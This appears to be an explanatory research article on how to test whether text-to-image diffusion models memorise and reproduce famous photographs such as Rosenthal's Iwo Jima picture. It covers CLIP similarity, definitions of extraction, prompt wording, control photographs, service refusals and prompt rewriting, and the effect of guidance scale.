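# Using embedding similarity to measure whether text-to-image models reproduce famous photographs

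## What it means for a model to reproduce a famous photograph

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written description, called a prompt. Models such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Imagen learned to do this from very large collections of captioned images, mostly from the web. They sometimes output an image that closely matches one from their training data. Researchers say a model has memorised a training image when it has retained enough detail to produce a near-copy of it. Memorisation matters for copyright and privacy, and it affects how much of a model's output is new.

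One way to check whether a model reproduces a famous photograph is to prompt the model for it, convert the original and the generated images into lists of numbers called embeddings, and compute how similar the lists are. *The Iconicity of the Generated Image* (van Noord and Garcia, 2025) examines whether iconic images have an especially large influence on what these models generate. It uses 26 photographs, including Joe Rosenthal's picture of US Marines raising a flag on Iwo Jima. The study combines a comparison of image similarity with a survey of viewers and an attribution analysis, which estimates how much a given training image influenced an output. It found no obvious influence for most of the photographs. Only the Iwo Jima picture had a consistently strong influence in the attribution analysis, which makes it a convenient but atypical example.

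### From noise to an image, and from an image to numbers

Most current text-to-image models are diffusion models. At bottom these are networks that remove noise from images, as Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, explain. During training, the software takes an image x and mixes it with random noise ε:

x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

The number a runs from 1, which leaves the image untouched, down to 0, which leaves only noise. The network receives the noisy image x′, the noise level and a numerical encoding of the caption, and predicts the noise. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and real noise.

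Generation starts from random noise, which is set by a number called the seed. The network uses the prompt to predict the noise, the software removes part of it, and these two steps repeat until an image remains. Different seeds normally give different pictures for the same prompt, but a memorised image can recur across seeds. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) found that Stable Diffusion can produce memorised images in a single denoising step, after which other prompts usually give only a blur.

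To compare the results, researchers use an encoder, a second trained network that turns an image into an embedding, which is a list of numbers (a vector). A widely used encoder is CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions. The version that Nasr and colleagues used turns a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into just 512 numbers. Images with related content receive embeddings that point in similar directions, and cosine similarity expresses how similar those directions are:

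cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. Van Noord and Garcia average these similarities over groups of images. Since CLIP embeddings mostly reflect what an image is about, a high similarity means that two images have similar content, but it doesn't show why they do.

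### Five kinds of likeness

Rosenthal's photograph shows six Marines raising a flagpole on Mount Suribachi on 23 February 1945. The image a model generates from a prompt about this event may be related to the photograph in several quite different ways.

The generated image may be a *near-identical copy*, with the same six figures in the same poses, the pole at the same slant, and differences no greater than those between two digital files of the same print.

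A generated image may *copy part of the photograph or its layout*. It could take the flag and pole from Rosenthal's Iwo Jima photograph but put them on a new hill. Or it could keep the arrangement, with a group of men at the foot of a diagonal pole, but show different men. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) saw the layout of Hokusai's Great Wave print persist in this way. They started with a prompt that named the work and the artist, then removed words until only "painting" and "wave" were left. All the images still had a wave shaped like Hokusai's.

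A model's output may be a *new image that evokes the photograph*, such as astronauts raising a flag on Mars in an echo of Joe Rosenthal's Iwo Jima photograph. Similarly, Thomas Franklin's 2001 photograph of three firefighters with a flag in the ruins of the World Trade Center is often compared with Rosenthal's, but it is not a copy. *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic, 2025) bases its evaluation on this distinction. It assesses whether an output calls the reference to mind and, separately, how much of the original's visual material it reuses. Recognisable outputs with heavy reuse are "regurgitation", recognisable outputs with little reuse are "transformation", and outputs that do not call the reference to mind are "independence".

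They applied this to five models and 767 cultural references, mainly artworks, album covers, films and series. Depending on the model and the type of reference, only 12 to 27 per cent of the recognised references reached a high transformation score. The score multiplies recognition by the absence of reuse, so a reference can miss a high score either because the model copied or because only some of its outputs were recognisable. Still, reuse varied widely even among the references that models evoked most reliably, so recognisability is a poor guide to copying.

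The output may also show a *recognisable person in a new picture*. The Iwo Jima photograph is an awkward example because the men's faces are hard to make out, and the Marine Corps corrected its list of their names in 1947, 2016 and 2019. But one of the six, Ira Hayes, became a public figure, so a model could learn his face from other photographs and produce a convincing picture of him sitting at a desk without copying anything from Rosenthal's photograph.

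Finally, the output may *share only the subject*, showing some Marines, a flag and a rocky hill from another side and in colour. Such an image matches the prompt, and a model could produce it even if the famous photograph was not in its training data.

All of these, except possibly Hayes at his desk, would probably be closer to Rosenthal's picture in CLIP's embedding space than an unrelated image would. A test based on embedding similarity therefore needs an additional way to tell them apart.

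### Definitions of copying

Researchers who want to count copies need stricter terms. Nasr and colleagues adapted theirs from work on language models, where extraction means getting a model to repeat a training text word for word. High-resolution images rarely match to the last pixel, so the definition allows a margin. A training image x is extractable from a model if there is an efficient algorithm that does not receive x as input and that obtains from the model an image x̂ with

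ℓ(x, x̂) ≤ δ

Here ℓ is a distance between images, and δ is the threshold below which two images count as the same. The distance is the square root of the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Stable Diffusion they set δ to 0.15. For comparison, saving an image as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" describes generating 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated training images. The model reproduced 94 of those training images closely enough to meet the definition. Checking by eye raised the total to 109 because some near-copies fell outside the threshold.

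A further definition, eidetic memorisation, also considers how many near-copies of an image are in the training data. An image is (k, ℓ, δ)-eidetic memorised if it is extractable and at most k images in the training data lie within δ of it. A small k means that the model memorised a picture that appeared rarely in its training data. Memorisation is less surprising when k is large, although it may still be a problem if the picture is under copyright. For a photograph as common as Rosenthal's, k is likely to be large.

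This approach is deliberately conservative. When Nasr and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a clearly recognisable Obama. But the nearest training images were more than 0.3 away, so the picture, like the imagined portrait of Hayes, does not count as memorised.

The definition concerns what some algorithm *can* obtain, so one success establishes extraction, but no number of failures rules it out, because another prompt or seed might have worked. The algorithm is not allowed to receive the image, but the definition does not address descriptions of it. A prompt that describes the six men, the pole and the hilltop supplies part of the content that the model is supposed to have retained.

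Somepalli and colleagues informally define a generated image as having replicated content if it contains an object, in the foreground or background, that appears identically in a training image. They ignore small changes like the flips that developers apply to training images to add variety. Rosenthal's flag and pole on a new hill would count as replication, but a pixel distance over the whole frame could easily miss them. A mirror image of the photograph would also count, even though its pixel distance from the original may be large.

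They leave out likeness of style and meaning because it is highly subjective and typically does not infringe intellectual property, and because many photographs have no well-defined style. The boundary is still not sharp. They report cases of what they call reconstructive memory, in which Stable Diffusion recalls an object that is equivalent to the source object but not identical pixel by pixel. The word "identically", taken literally, would exclude these cases. They concede that the degree of similarity required is subjective, and present their results so that readers can judge for themselves.

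Webster distinguishes copies according to how one finds the original, and calls them all "verbatims":

- In a *matching* copy, the output reproduces the training image that belonged to the caption in the prompt. Webster generates images from several seeds, takes the smallest squared pixel difference from that image, and compares it with a threshold.
- In a *retrieval* copy, the output reproduces some other training image. One has to find it first, by searching the training data for the nearest CLIP embeddings.
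- In a *template* copy, the output reproduces a training image except in one fixed region. After the search, Webster covers that region with a mask m and measures only the rest: ‖m ⊙ (neighbour − output)‖², where ⊙ multiplies the images pixel by pixel.

Template copies typically come from online shops, which publish the same photograph of a furnished room with different carpet colours. Removing duplicates from the training data does not fully prevent these copies, because the pictures are not identical. Webster found 71 matching copies and 45 template copies in Stable Diffusion 1, compared with 4 matching copies and 21 template copies in Stable Diffusion 2, whose developers had removed duplicates.

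Rosenthal's photograph also circulates in altered versions. Activists in the 1960s put a peace symbol on the flag, and *Time* magazine replaced the flag with a tree in 2008. A model trained on enough of these variants could reproduce the men and the hill faithfully and vary only what is on the pole. Webster's method might detect this, but it can miss a copy that is cropped slightly differently or slightly distorted, even when the copying is obvious to a viewer.

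*Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) reports that harmless prompts of the sort ordinary users write can bring out memorised content, even without a deliberate attack.

None of these definitions covers an image that merely evokes a photograph, shows the same recognisable person or shares its subject. They concern what a model outputs, which is narrower than what it has retained. Somepalli and colleagues point out that a model may have memorised data but never generate it spontaneously.

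If a definition relies on a threshold, it also matters how often an image that the model has not memorised would pass. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, object that nearly all existing detectors compare a score with a threshold without establishing this rate. They compared images from MemBench, a benchmark of memorised images and the prompts that trigger them, with control images that the model had not memorised. When they limited the expected share of false positives among the flagged images to 5 per cent, 36 of the 61 benchmark images stood out from the controls. The number was 46 when they used a score that detects occasional rather than typical copying. The count therefore depends partly on whether the definition requires a model to copy an image usually or only occasionally.

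### Why famous photographs are useful, and why they are awkward

Saleh and van Noord (2022), in *The Computational Memorability of Iconic Images*, adopt a definition of iconic photographs as pictures that people across social groups and generations recall and recognise, that are connected with specific historical events, and that carry emotional significance. The definition does not mention how a picture looks. When they ran the 26 iconic photographs through a network that predicts how well people will remember an image, most scored rather low compared with ordinary newspaper photographs. If a model retains these pictures better than others, repetition in the training data is a likelier reason than striking visual qualities.

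In *Distant reading 940,000 online circulations of 26 iconic photographs*, Smits and Ros retrieved 940,000 online appearances of these photographs from 1995 to 2020. This repetition makes the photographs good candidates for memorisation, since Nasr and colleagues extracted images mostly where the training data held at least 100 near-duplicates, although they searched specifically among duplicated images. Webster adds that duplication alone is not sufficient, as models never reproduce many heavily repeated images.

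A famous photograph also has one known original, so researchers do not have to search a huge set of training images for a match. Somepalli and colleagues could search only 12 million images, less than 0.6 per cent of Stable Diffusion's training data, and knew they were missing copies. With Rosenthal's picture, researchers can compare every output directly with the photograph.

Researchers can also check whether the photograph was available to learn from. Van Noord and Garcia confirmed that all 26 photographs are in LAION-5B, a public collection of about five billion captioned images from the web. LAION collections supplied the training data for early versions of Stable Diffusion. But developers filter such collections and remove duplicates before training, so a photograph's presence in LAION-5B does not establish how many copies, if any, a particular model was trained on.

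The circulation that makes the photographs promising also makes a match harder to interpret. Rosenthal's image appeared on 3.5 million war-bond posters and on postage stamps. The Marine Corps War Memorial near Washington, which visitors photograph from many angles, is based on it. A Marine cameraman, Bill Genaust, stood about three feet from Rosenthal and filmed the same moment from almost the same position. A generated image with six men and a slanting pole could derive from any of these. If it reproduced a tourist's picture of the bronze memorial, the model would have memorised a training image other than Rosenthal's photograph.

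A new picture can also imitate an older icon's composition or subject rather than copy it, which scholars call intericonicity. Van Noord and Garcia use the media scholar David Perlmutter's distinction between two kinds of icon. A *discrete* icon is a single, extremely famous picture tied to a specific event, like Rosenthal's. A *generic* icon is a type of scene that recurs in many pictures with shared features, such as a polar bear on melting ice. Their study covers only discrete icons, which is sensible for a test of copying because a generic icon has no original to compare the output with.

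In practice the two kinds overlap. Rouquet describes how the iconic press photographs of the Vietnam War lost some of their historical context with every reprint and came to work as pure symbols. Something similar has happened to Rosenthal's photograph of the flag on Iwo Jima. Soldiers raising a flag on captured ground is now a stock scene, and Yevgeny Khaldei's 1945 photograph from the Reichstag is another famous example. A model that had learned the scene from hundreds of such pictures could produce an image with a high similarity to Rosenthal's photograph without having retained the photograph itself.

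## Choosing the photographs and wording the prompts

The test starts with a list of famous photographs. Van Noord and Garcia used the 26 photographs that Smits and Ros had already traced through some 940,000 online appearances. Nobody chose these pictures for how well a model reproduces them, which guards against a common bias. Demonstrations of copying often start from a striking output instead. *Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz* (2023), which a concept artist submitted to a US Senate subcommittee while she was suing Midjourney, shows Steve McCurry's *Afghan Girl* beside a Midjourney image. A pair like this can show that a close match is possible, but not how often one occurs or which other photographs a model fails to reproduce.

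The 26 photographs run from Dorothea Lange's *Migrant Mother* and Robert Capa's *Falling Soldier*, both from 1936, to Nilüfer Demir's 2015 picture of Alan Kurdi, a two-year-old boy lying dead on a beach. All but five date from the twentieth century. Seven show events in the United States, and others, such as the Iwo Jima flag and the hooded prisoner at Abu Ghraib, come from American wars. Van Noord and Garcia acknowledge that the list reflects a mainly American and Western view, and say that models and their training data do too. This probably makes copies easier to find, and a photograph's obscurity is unlikely to explain a low score. But the results may not apply to photographs that are famous mainly in Brazil or India.

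Whether a prompt works depends on both how widely the photograph circulated and which words accompanied it in the training data. A photograph can appear on thousands of pages with captions that describe the event but don't include the photograph's title.

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic selected their 767 cultural references by searching Wikidata, a structured database connected to Wikipedia, for works with more than 20 links to Wikipedia articles in different languages. They also used software to remove titles containing proper names, such as *Mona Lisa*, because a distinctive name can cue one particular training image. The software missed some titles, including *Napoleon Crossing the Alps*, but a strict filter would exclude *Raising the Flag on Iwo Jima*. Photojournalism makes up only 3.3 per cent of the collection, or about 25 items, so their results may not hold for news photographs. De Rosa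 Palmini and Cetinic do show that titles are realistic prompts, since the 767 titles appear in about 6 per cent of the prompts in DiffusionDB, a large collection of prompts from real users.

### Three prompts for each photograph

Van Noord and Garcia wrote three prompts for each photograph. The *name* is the photograph's title alone. The *template* puts the title after "A photograph of". The *description* states the setting and content of the picture and begins with "Photograph of".

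The table shows results for three of the photographs. The influence score is an attribution tool's estimate, from 0 to 100, of the probability that the original influenced the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Van Noord and Garcia treat anything below 1 as no influence. The last column gives the share of viewers who said they knew the picture behind a generated image. It covers only the name and description prompts, and each percentage comes from one image and at most eight viewers.

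| Photograph | Description, after "Photograph of" | Influence score: name / template / description | Viewers who recognised it: name / description |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Migrant Mother* | "destitute mother with her children" | below 1 / below 1 / 2.8 | 0% / 0% |
| *Guerrillero Heroico* | "Argentine revolutionary Che Guevara" | below 1 / below 1 / 69.4 | 0% / 57% |
| *Afghan Girl* | "an Afghan refugee in Pakistan during the Soviet–Afghan War" | 14.2 / 14.6 / 1.1 | 50% / 29% |

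No wording worked well for *Migrant Mother*. Van Noord and Garcia report that the generated images did not show white people, and attribute this to stereotypes associated with the word "migrant". That may explain the results for the name and the template, but the description does not contain the word, so something else must have shaped those images. The description also leaves out the woman's hand at her chin and the two children who turn their faces away.

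PetaPixel's *I Recreated the Most Iconic Photos of All Time With AI*, an informal test of Midjourney v6 and DALL-E 3 from March 2024, used a fuller prompt that combined the words "migrant mother" with the year 1936, the woman's distant gaze and the children burying their faces. Midjourney then produced what the article calls a very recognisable version. The test cannot separate the effect of the model and its training from the effect of the extra detail.

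*Guerrillero Heroico* is Alberto Korda's 1960 portrait of Che Guevara. The Spanish title did not produce a recognisable Guevara, but the description did, with the highest influence score of any photograph in the study. The description only names Guevara and does not mention the beret, the star on it or his upward gaze. As with the imagined portrait of Ira Hayes, a recognisable face is not enough to show that the model copied Korda's photograph.

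For *Afghan Girl*, the title worked better than the description. The influence score was about 14 with the title and about 1 with the description. The title identifies the subject as a girl, but the description mentions only a refugee, and the models changed the subject's gender. According to van Noord and Garcia, some images closely mimicked McCurry's photograph but consistently lacked the girl's famous green eyes.

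The study's descriptions differ in the kind of information they give. The description of the Abu Ghraib photograph includes the box, the wires and the covered head. The one for the Kent State shootings gives the numbers of dead and wounded, which a picture can't show, and leaves out the kneeling woman at the centre of the photograph. The description of Rosenthal's photograph nearly repeats the title, with "marines" and "battle" added, so the photograph's consistently high influence score comes from three unusually similar wordings.

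### What a title and a description can show

Prompting with a photograph's title tests whether the model associates the title with the picture. The words "Migrant Mother" do not specify a composition, so if the output has the photograph's hand at the chin and two averted heads, those details probably came from training.

When a model fails to reproduce a photograph from its title, the failure is harder to interpret. *Tank Man* is the usual name for Jeff Widener's 1989 photograph of a man in front of a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square, but "tank man" could equally mean a soldier. Van Noord and Garcia found that prompts with "tank" or "soldier" mostly gave images in the style of cartoons or video games. No viewer recognised the photograph from the image generated with the title, while 71 per cent recognised it from the image generated with the description. The title was probably too ambiguous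 to test what the model had retained.

A description removes much of the ambiguity but also supplies some of the photograph's content. For Kevin Carter's *Vulture and the Little Girl*, the title gave an influence score below 1, while a description placing a starving child in the foreground and a hooded vulture nearby raised the score to 20.9. However, van Noord and Garcia note that the new images did not match the photograph in composition or look, and that the attribution seemed to depend mainly on shared meaning. The same objection applies to CLIP similarity. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, average similarity rises from 0.65 with names to 0.74 with descriptions, but part of that rise does not require the model to have memorized any photograph.

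PetaPixel's prompt for *Afghan Girl* specified the year, the brand of film, the head-and-shoulders framing, the green eyes and the red scarf draped loosely over the head. The article describes Midjourney's result as scarily close, but nearly every feature that a viewer might cite as evidence of copying was already in the prompt. The writer also chose the best of Midjourney's four images, which made a close match more likely.

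Detailed prompts don't always produce a likeness, though. For the Beatles' *Abbey Road* cover, PetaPixel specified the crossing, the London street, the year and the clothes of all four men in order, and both systems failed. A close match from a description may therefore still depend partly on what the model has learned about the picture. To find out how much, we need to know how well descriptions of similar length work for pictures that are not famous.

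Neither title prompts nor description prompts can establish that a photograph is absent from a model. With titles alone, van Noord and Garcia's attribution tool detected an influence for 8 of the 26 photographs. Adding "A photograph of" before the title also gave 8, but this set gained *Tank Man* and Nick Ut's *Accidental Napalm* and lost *V-J Day in Times Square* and the assassination of Inejiro Asanuma. The same addition raised the score for Margaret Bourke-White's picture of Gandhi at his spinning wheel from 1.7 to 17.2. Descriptions gave 18 photographs. The total across all three wordings is 19 because the Kent State picture passed the cut-off with both title prompts but not with the description.

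Some of these 19 may be false positives, and three attempts give more chances of an accidental match than one. Still, changing a few words in the prompt can clearly change a photograph's result, even when a person would think of the same photograph from either wording.

Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Finding DoRI*, provide stronger evidence that a model can retain an image that its usual prompt no longer produces. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompts that earlier researchers had linked to memorised images, and counted an image as reproduced if at least one of ten outputs closely matched it. The original prompts reproduced 98 per cent of the images. They then applied two existing methods that remove the network weights most active during such copying. The share fell to 20 per cent with one method and to zero with the other.

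Next they looked for other triggers by directly adjusting a prompt's text embedding, its numerical encoding, in small steps so that the model predicted the noise in the memorised image more and more accurately. With these adjusted embeddings, the weakened models again reproduced 99 and 72 per cent of the images. Removing the weights had stopped the usual prompts from producing the images but had not deleted the images from the models.

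In a further experiment on the original model, they took one memorised image and started from 100 random text embeddings. After 50 steps of adjustment, all 100 produced the image, although the embeddings were further apart than at the start. Fifty steps almost never produced an image that the model had not memorised, and reliably reproducing such images took more than 500. This suggests that the adjustment was not simply writing the picture into the embeddings.

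The experiment shows that the original caption is only one of many possible inputs that can produce a memorised image, so a low score after a single title does not rule out reproduction from other inputs. It does not establish that a hundred ordinary prompts would work, because the encodings are not sentences that anyone could type. The procedure also needs the target image, which the definition of extraction in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* does not allow.

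### How much the wording matters

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic changed the wording of their prompts in two controlled ways. For the synonym variant, a language model replaced one content word of the title, turning *The Scream* into "The Shriek". For the literal description, a model that accepts images described the work without naming it, the artist or the place. They then counted how many references the text-to-image models still evoked, using a threshold on CLIP similarity.

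The models failed to evoke most of the same images when a synonym or description replaced the title. Imagen 4 evoked 233 of the 374 still images from their titles, but only 73 of those from the synonym and 82 from the description. Stable Diffusion 3 evoked 200 from their titles, but only 23 of those from the synonym and 25 from the description. Descriptions generally worked better than synonyms, except for Stable Diffusion 2 on still images.

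The synonym result is particularly useful for testing copying because a synonym can help separate a prompt's content from its role as a label. "The Shriek" means nearly the same as "The Scream", so a model that worked only from meaning should produce similar pictures for both. If the likeness to the painting disappears when the familiar word is replaced, the model had probably tied the picture to the title itself.

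These findings seem to conflict with van Noord and Garcia's, whose descriptions brought the images closer to the originals, but the two studies used different kinds of description. Van Noord and Garcia's include the names Che Guevara, Buzz Aldrin and the Hindenburg, while De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic's leave out identifying names. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic also counted surviving references only among works that a model had already evoked from the title. Their counts therefore exclude any photograph like *Guerrillero Heroico*, for which the title fails but another wording works.

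Some titles work much better than others as prompts. To find out why, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic tested how features of each reference and its title correlated with how reliably Stable Diffusion 2.1 evoked that reference. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they show no consistent relation and −1 when one reverses the other. They estimated the training-data features from LAION-400M, a smaller public collection, because the model's exact training set is not public.

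Text uniqueness, meaning how far a title lies from the most similar captions in the collection, mattered most consistently. Its correlation with recognition was 0.50 for still images and 0.44 for films and series. The number of related image and caption pairs, after the removal of near-duplicates, correlated much more weakly, at 0.16 and 0.19. *The Kiss*, *Wish You Were Here* and *A Night at the Opera* all occur often in the data, yet the model almost never evoked the works from these titles, because the phrases accompany too many other pictures.

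These correlations across works do not prove that an unusual title causes recognition, but that explanation fits the photographs well. *Falling Man*, *Situation Room* and *Burning Monk* use everyday words that could describe many pictures. A researcher who compares photographs using only their titles as prompts may partly be measuring how distinctive the titles are.

For still images, creation date correlated even more strongly (−0.63), so the model evoked older works more reliably. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic suggest that this is because people have reproduced canonical artworks more often online. Date may also stand in for the type of work, since old paintings and recent album covers lie at opposite ends of the date range. It is doubtful whether the pattern applies to photographs from 1936 to 2015. Van Noord and Garcia saw no relationship between a photograph's year and how often viewers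 recognised it, though with only 26 photographs and eight viewers they could easily have missed one.

A few words can also act as triggers inside a longer prompt. In *Memory Triggers*, Naseh, Roh and Houmansadr (2023) examined this with Van Gogh's paintings of almond blossom. They generated 500 images for each of five prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted how many came close to the painting in the training data, using a similarity threshold of 0.70 that they set by hand.

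The keywords "Van Gogh almond blossoming" alone gave 87.2 per cent close matches. A short sentence about Van Gogh's vision of almond trees in spring gave 93 per cent, and a longer one gave 90.4 per cent. The share dropped to 37 per cent when the prompt described a library with a Van Gogh book open at the painting, and to 5.4 per cent when it described digital art that animates the life cycle of almond blossom.

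The last prompt omits Van Gogh's name, but it also specifies a different medium and subject, so the missing name may not be the only reason for the fall. For *The Starry Night*, keeping the phrase "starry night" intact may have mattered more than naming the artist. A prompt about robots painting Van Gogh masterpieces during a night-time power cut gave 18.6 per cent close matches, while a nonsensical one about a rubber wader under "this starry night" gave 35.6 per cent without mentioning Van Gogh. The threshold for this painting was 0.83, so its percentages are not comparable with those for almond blossom.

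Naseh and colleagues relate the effect to how exclusively the training data links words to a picture. Among LAION-400M images with "almond" and "blossoming" in the caption, about 52 per cent belonged to groups of near-identical Van Gogh images. For "sunflowers" the figure was 2 per cent. They conclude that a prompt must include Van Gogh's name for the model to produce his sunflowers. By the same reasoning, "Iwo Jima" should be a much stronger trigger for Rosenthal's photograph than "flag".

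Trigger words can also add single objects. Naseh and colleagues prompted a fine-tuned version of the model for an astronaut in a Russian spacesuit, and 97.8 per cent of the images contained a US flag. Among the training images they sampled with "astronaut" in the caption, about 10 per cent contained one. A detail that appears in both the output and a famous photograph, but not in the prompt, may therefore come from a general tendency of the model, so it is not enough to identify that photograph as the source.

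### When a service blocks or rewrites the prompt

The discussion so far assumes that the model receives the prompt as the researcher wrote it. This is easy to ensure with open models such as Stable Diffusion, which researchers can run themselves. Commercial services may use other software that changes the prompt before it reaches the model.

Some services reject prompts because of single words. The Intercept (2023) quoted a message in which Midjourney announced that the word "abortion" was banned. A filter on "Afghan" would block all three of van Noord and Garcia's prompts for McCurry's photograph, since each contains the word. In PetaPixel's test, Midjourney accepted a prompt with "Afghan girl", but DALL-E 3 rejected Muhammad Ali's name. Filters can change, so a study of a commercial service needs to record the date and every refusal.

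Refusals can also distort the comparison between photographs. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) reports up to 25 attempts per prompt with DALL-E 3. Almost all the prompts it refused were political, and it refused those about non-Western countries more often. Google's Imagen 3 produced images for all prompts. In a set that includes *Tank Man* and the founding of the People's Republic of China, the photographs missing from the DALL-E 3 results are unlikely to be a random selection. A refused prompt should count as missing data, not as a similarity of zero, because a refusal doesn't show what the image model has retained.

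Prompt rewriting is harder to notice. DALL-E 3 returns the revised prompt with the image, so a researcher can see what changed. Other services may not disclose the revised prompt, and a company can add or remove the rewriting step without renaming its model. Later systems may not handle prompts the way DALL-E 3 did.

If a language model expands the prompt "Migrant Mother" into a description of a tired woman with her hand at her chin and two children turning away, the researcher is unknowingly running a description test. The language model connected the title to the photograph, and the image model may only have followed the description. Rewriting can also lower a score, for example by replacing "Che Guevara" with "a bearded revolutionary". If the service rewrites the prompt separately for each image, the images will differ because of the wording as well as the seed.

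Prompt rewriting could affect comparisons between models. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic found that Imagen 4 was the most robust to synonyms, but it was the only proprietary model of the five they tested, and they accessed it through an outside hosting service. Any rewriting there would have looked like robustness in the model itself.

Open models are therefore the better choice for claims about what an image model has memorised. When a service returns its revised prompts, researchers can enter them into an open model without the original title. If that model produces an equally close match, the revised text may have supplied most of the content. Prompt rewriting matters less for claims about what users of a service can obtain, because those claims concern the service as a whole.

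### Combining several wordings with controls

A sound test uses several wordings for each photograph and reports them separately. For *Migrant Mother* they could be:

- the title, alone and after "A photograph of";
- the title with one word changed, such as "Migrant Parent";
- a caption that accompanied the photograph in the training data, if the data is public;
- the circumstances without the composition, such as a farm worker and her children in a Californian camp in 1936;
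- the composition without the title, including the hand at the chin and the averted faces.

The original caption belongs on the list because *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* and Webster's study both used such captions. Van Noord and Garcia used their own wording or established titles, which may miss the phrase the model learned. A likeness that appears with "Migrant Mother" but not with "Migrant Parent" suggests that the model has learned to link the title to the photograph. A likeness that appears only when the prompt describes the composition is much weaker evidence of memorisation.

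The controls should be ordinary photographs of the same kind of scene. Lange and her colleagues at the US Farm Security Administration took many pictures of poor rural families that never became famous. For each of these, the researcher writes a description with about as much detail as the one for *Migrant Mother*, generates images from it, and compares them with the ordinary photograph. The quantity of interest is then a difference:

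D = S(famous photograph) − S(ordinary photographs)

Here S is the average similarity between a photograph and the images generated from its description, and the second term is the mean of S over several ordinary photographs. To use invented numbers, if *Migrant Mother* scored 0.74 and the ordinary photographs averaged 0.72, most of the apparent success would come from the description. If the ordinary photographs averaged 0.55, much more of the similarity would need another explanation. Having one vision-language model write all the descriptions from the same instructions would keep the researcher from favouring the famous photograph. Someone still has to check the descriptions, because the model may recognise *Migrant Mother* and add details from memory.

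Researchers should also compare the images from the control prompts with the famous photograph. If a prompt for an unknown farm family yields images as close to Lange's picture as its title does, the shared subject may explain the score. But a very famous photograph may influence the control images too, much as Hokusai's wave kept appearing in Somepalli and colleagues' experiment after they removed his name. A prompt for marines raising a flag on some other island might produce Rosenthal's diagonal pole and huddled men. The difference in scores would then be small even though the model had learned the photograph thoroughly, so researchers also need to look at the control images. For portraits, changing the person's name in the prompt can serve as another control.

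The researcher should use the same number of prompts for every photograph, famous or ordinary, and finalize them before generating any images. The best score from five prompts will usually be higher than the score from one, even for a picture the model has never seen.

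## Generating the images: guidance scale, number of images and choice of model

Once the prompts are final, the researcher chooses a model, the number of images to generate and the guidance scale, a number that controls how closely each image follows the prompt. All three choices can change the similarity scores, even for a photograph that the model has not memorised.

Van Noord and Garcia generated 50 images for each photograph and prompt type with each of two models, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, for a total of 7,800 images (26 photographs × 3 prompt types × 50 images × 2 models). They did not intervene by hand or, as PetaPixel did, pick the best results. For the older model they copied the settings of an earlier attribution study, with a guidance scale of 6. For the newer one they used a guidance scale of 7, 20 denoising steps and the negative prompt "lowres,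 low quality, worst quality", which lists what the image should not look like.

The two models' images were about equally similar to the originals, but this doesn't show that the models reproduce famous photographs equally well, because the settings changed along with the model. Van Noord and Garcia suggest that guidance may explain why the newer model's images resembled each other slightly more, and note that a guidance scale of 6 on one model is not directly comparable to 7 on the other. The negative prompt also differed. Steering away from low quality may also steer images away from the grain or blur found in many of the 26 photographs, such as Capa's *Falling Soldier*.

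### How guidance works

The standard method is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the software deletes the caption from a random share of the examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without a caption. Deleting 10 or 20 per cent of the captions worked about equally well, and deleting half worked worse. During generation, the network makes both predictions at every step, and the software combines them:

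ε̂ = ε(x, ∅) + s · [ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)]

Here x is the noisy image, c is the prompt, ∅ is an empty prompt and s is the guidance scale. The part in square brackets is the difference the prompt makes. At s = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at s = 1 the result is the prediction with the prompt. Above 1 the software exaggerates the prompt's effect. For example, if the network predicts a noise value of 0.2 for one pixel without the prompt and 0.5 with it, the combined prediction is 0.5 at scale 1, 1.1 at scale 3 and 2.3 at scale 7.

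The same scale can guide two models by different amounts, because the formula multiplies it by a difference whose size depends on the network, its training and how it encodes text. A negative prompt also changes the calculation, because in the usual implementation it replaces the empty prompt.

Notation for the guidance scale varies between papers. Ho and Salimans use w = s − 1, so their w = 0 is a scale of 1 here.

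The formula has a basis in probability. Let p(x) be the distribution of all images and p(x | c) the distribution of images with caption c. By Bayes' rule, the probability that c is the caption of a given image x is proportional to p(x | c) / p(x). To favour images that fit the caption unusually well, one can raise this ratio to the power s:

pₛ(x) ∝ p(x) · [p(x | c) / p(x)]ˢ

Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference and the power into a multiplier:

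log pₛ(x) = log p(x) + s · [log p(x | c) − log p(x)] + constant

The noise that a diffusion model predicts is approximately the slope of the log probability, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the noise level, so replacing each log probability with the matching noise prediction gives the guidance formula. The match is not exact for a real network because its two predictions need not correspond to any consistent set of probabilities, as Ho and Salimans point out.

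### Why guidance makes images more alike

A simple example shows how the formula affects variety. Suppose a single number describes each image. Across all images, this number follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Among images that fit the prompt, it also follows a bell curve, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. If guidance worked exactly as intended, its output would follow a bell curve with mean 8s / (1 + 3s) and variance 4 / (1 + 3s).

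| Guidance scale | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 0.63 |
| 7 | 2.55 | 0.43 |

As the guidance scale rises, the images move further from the overall average, and their spread falls by more than half. The example contains no training image, so memorisation cannot be the cause. Strong guidance makes the model more likely to generate images that are typical of the prompt and untypical of everything else, which occupy a small region.

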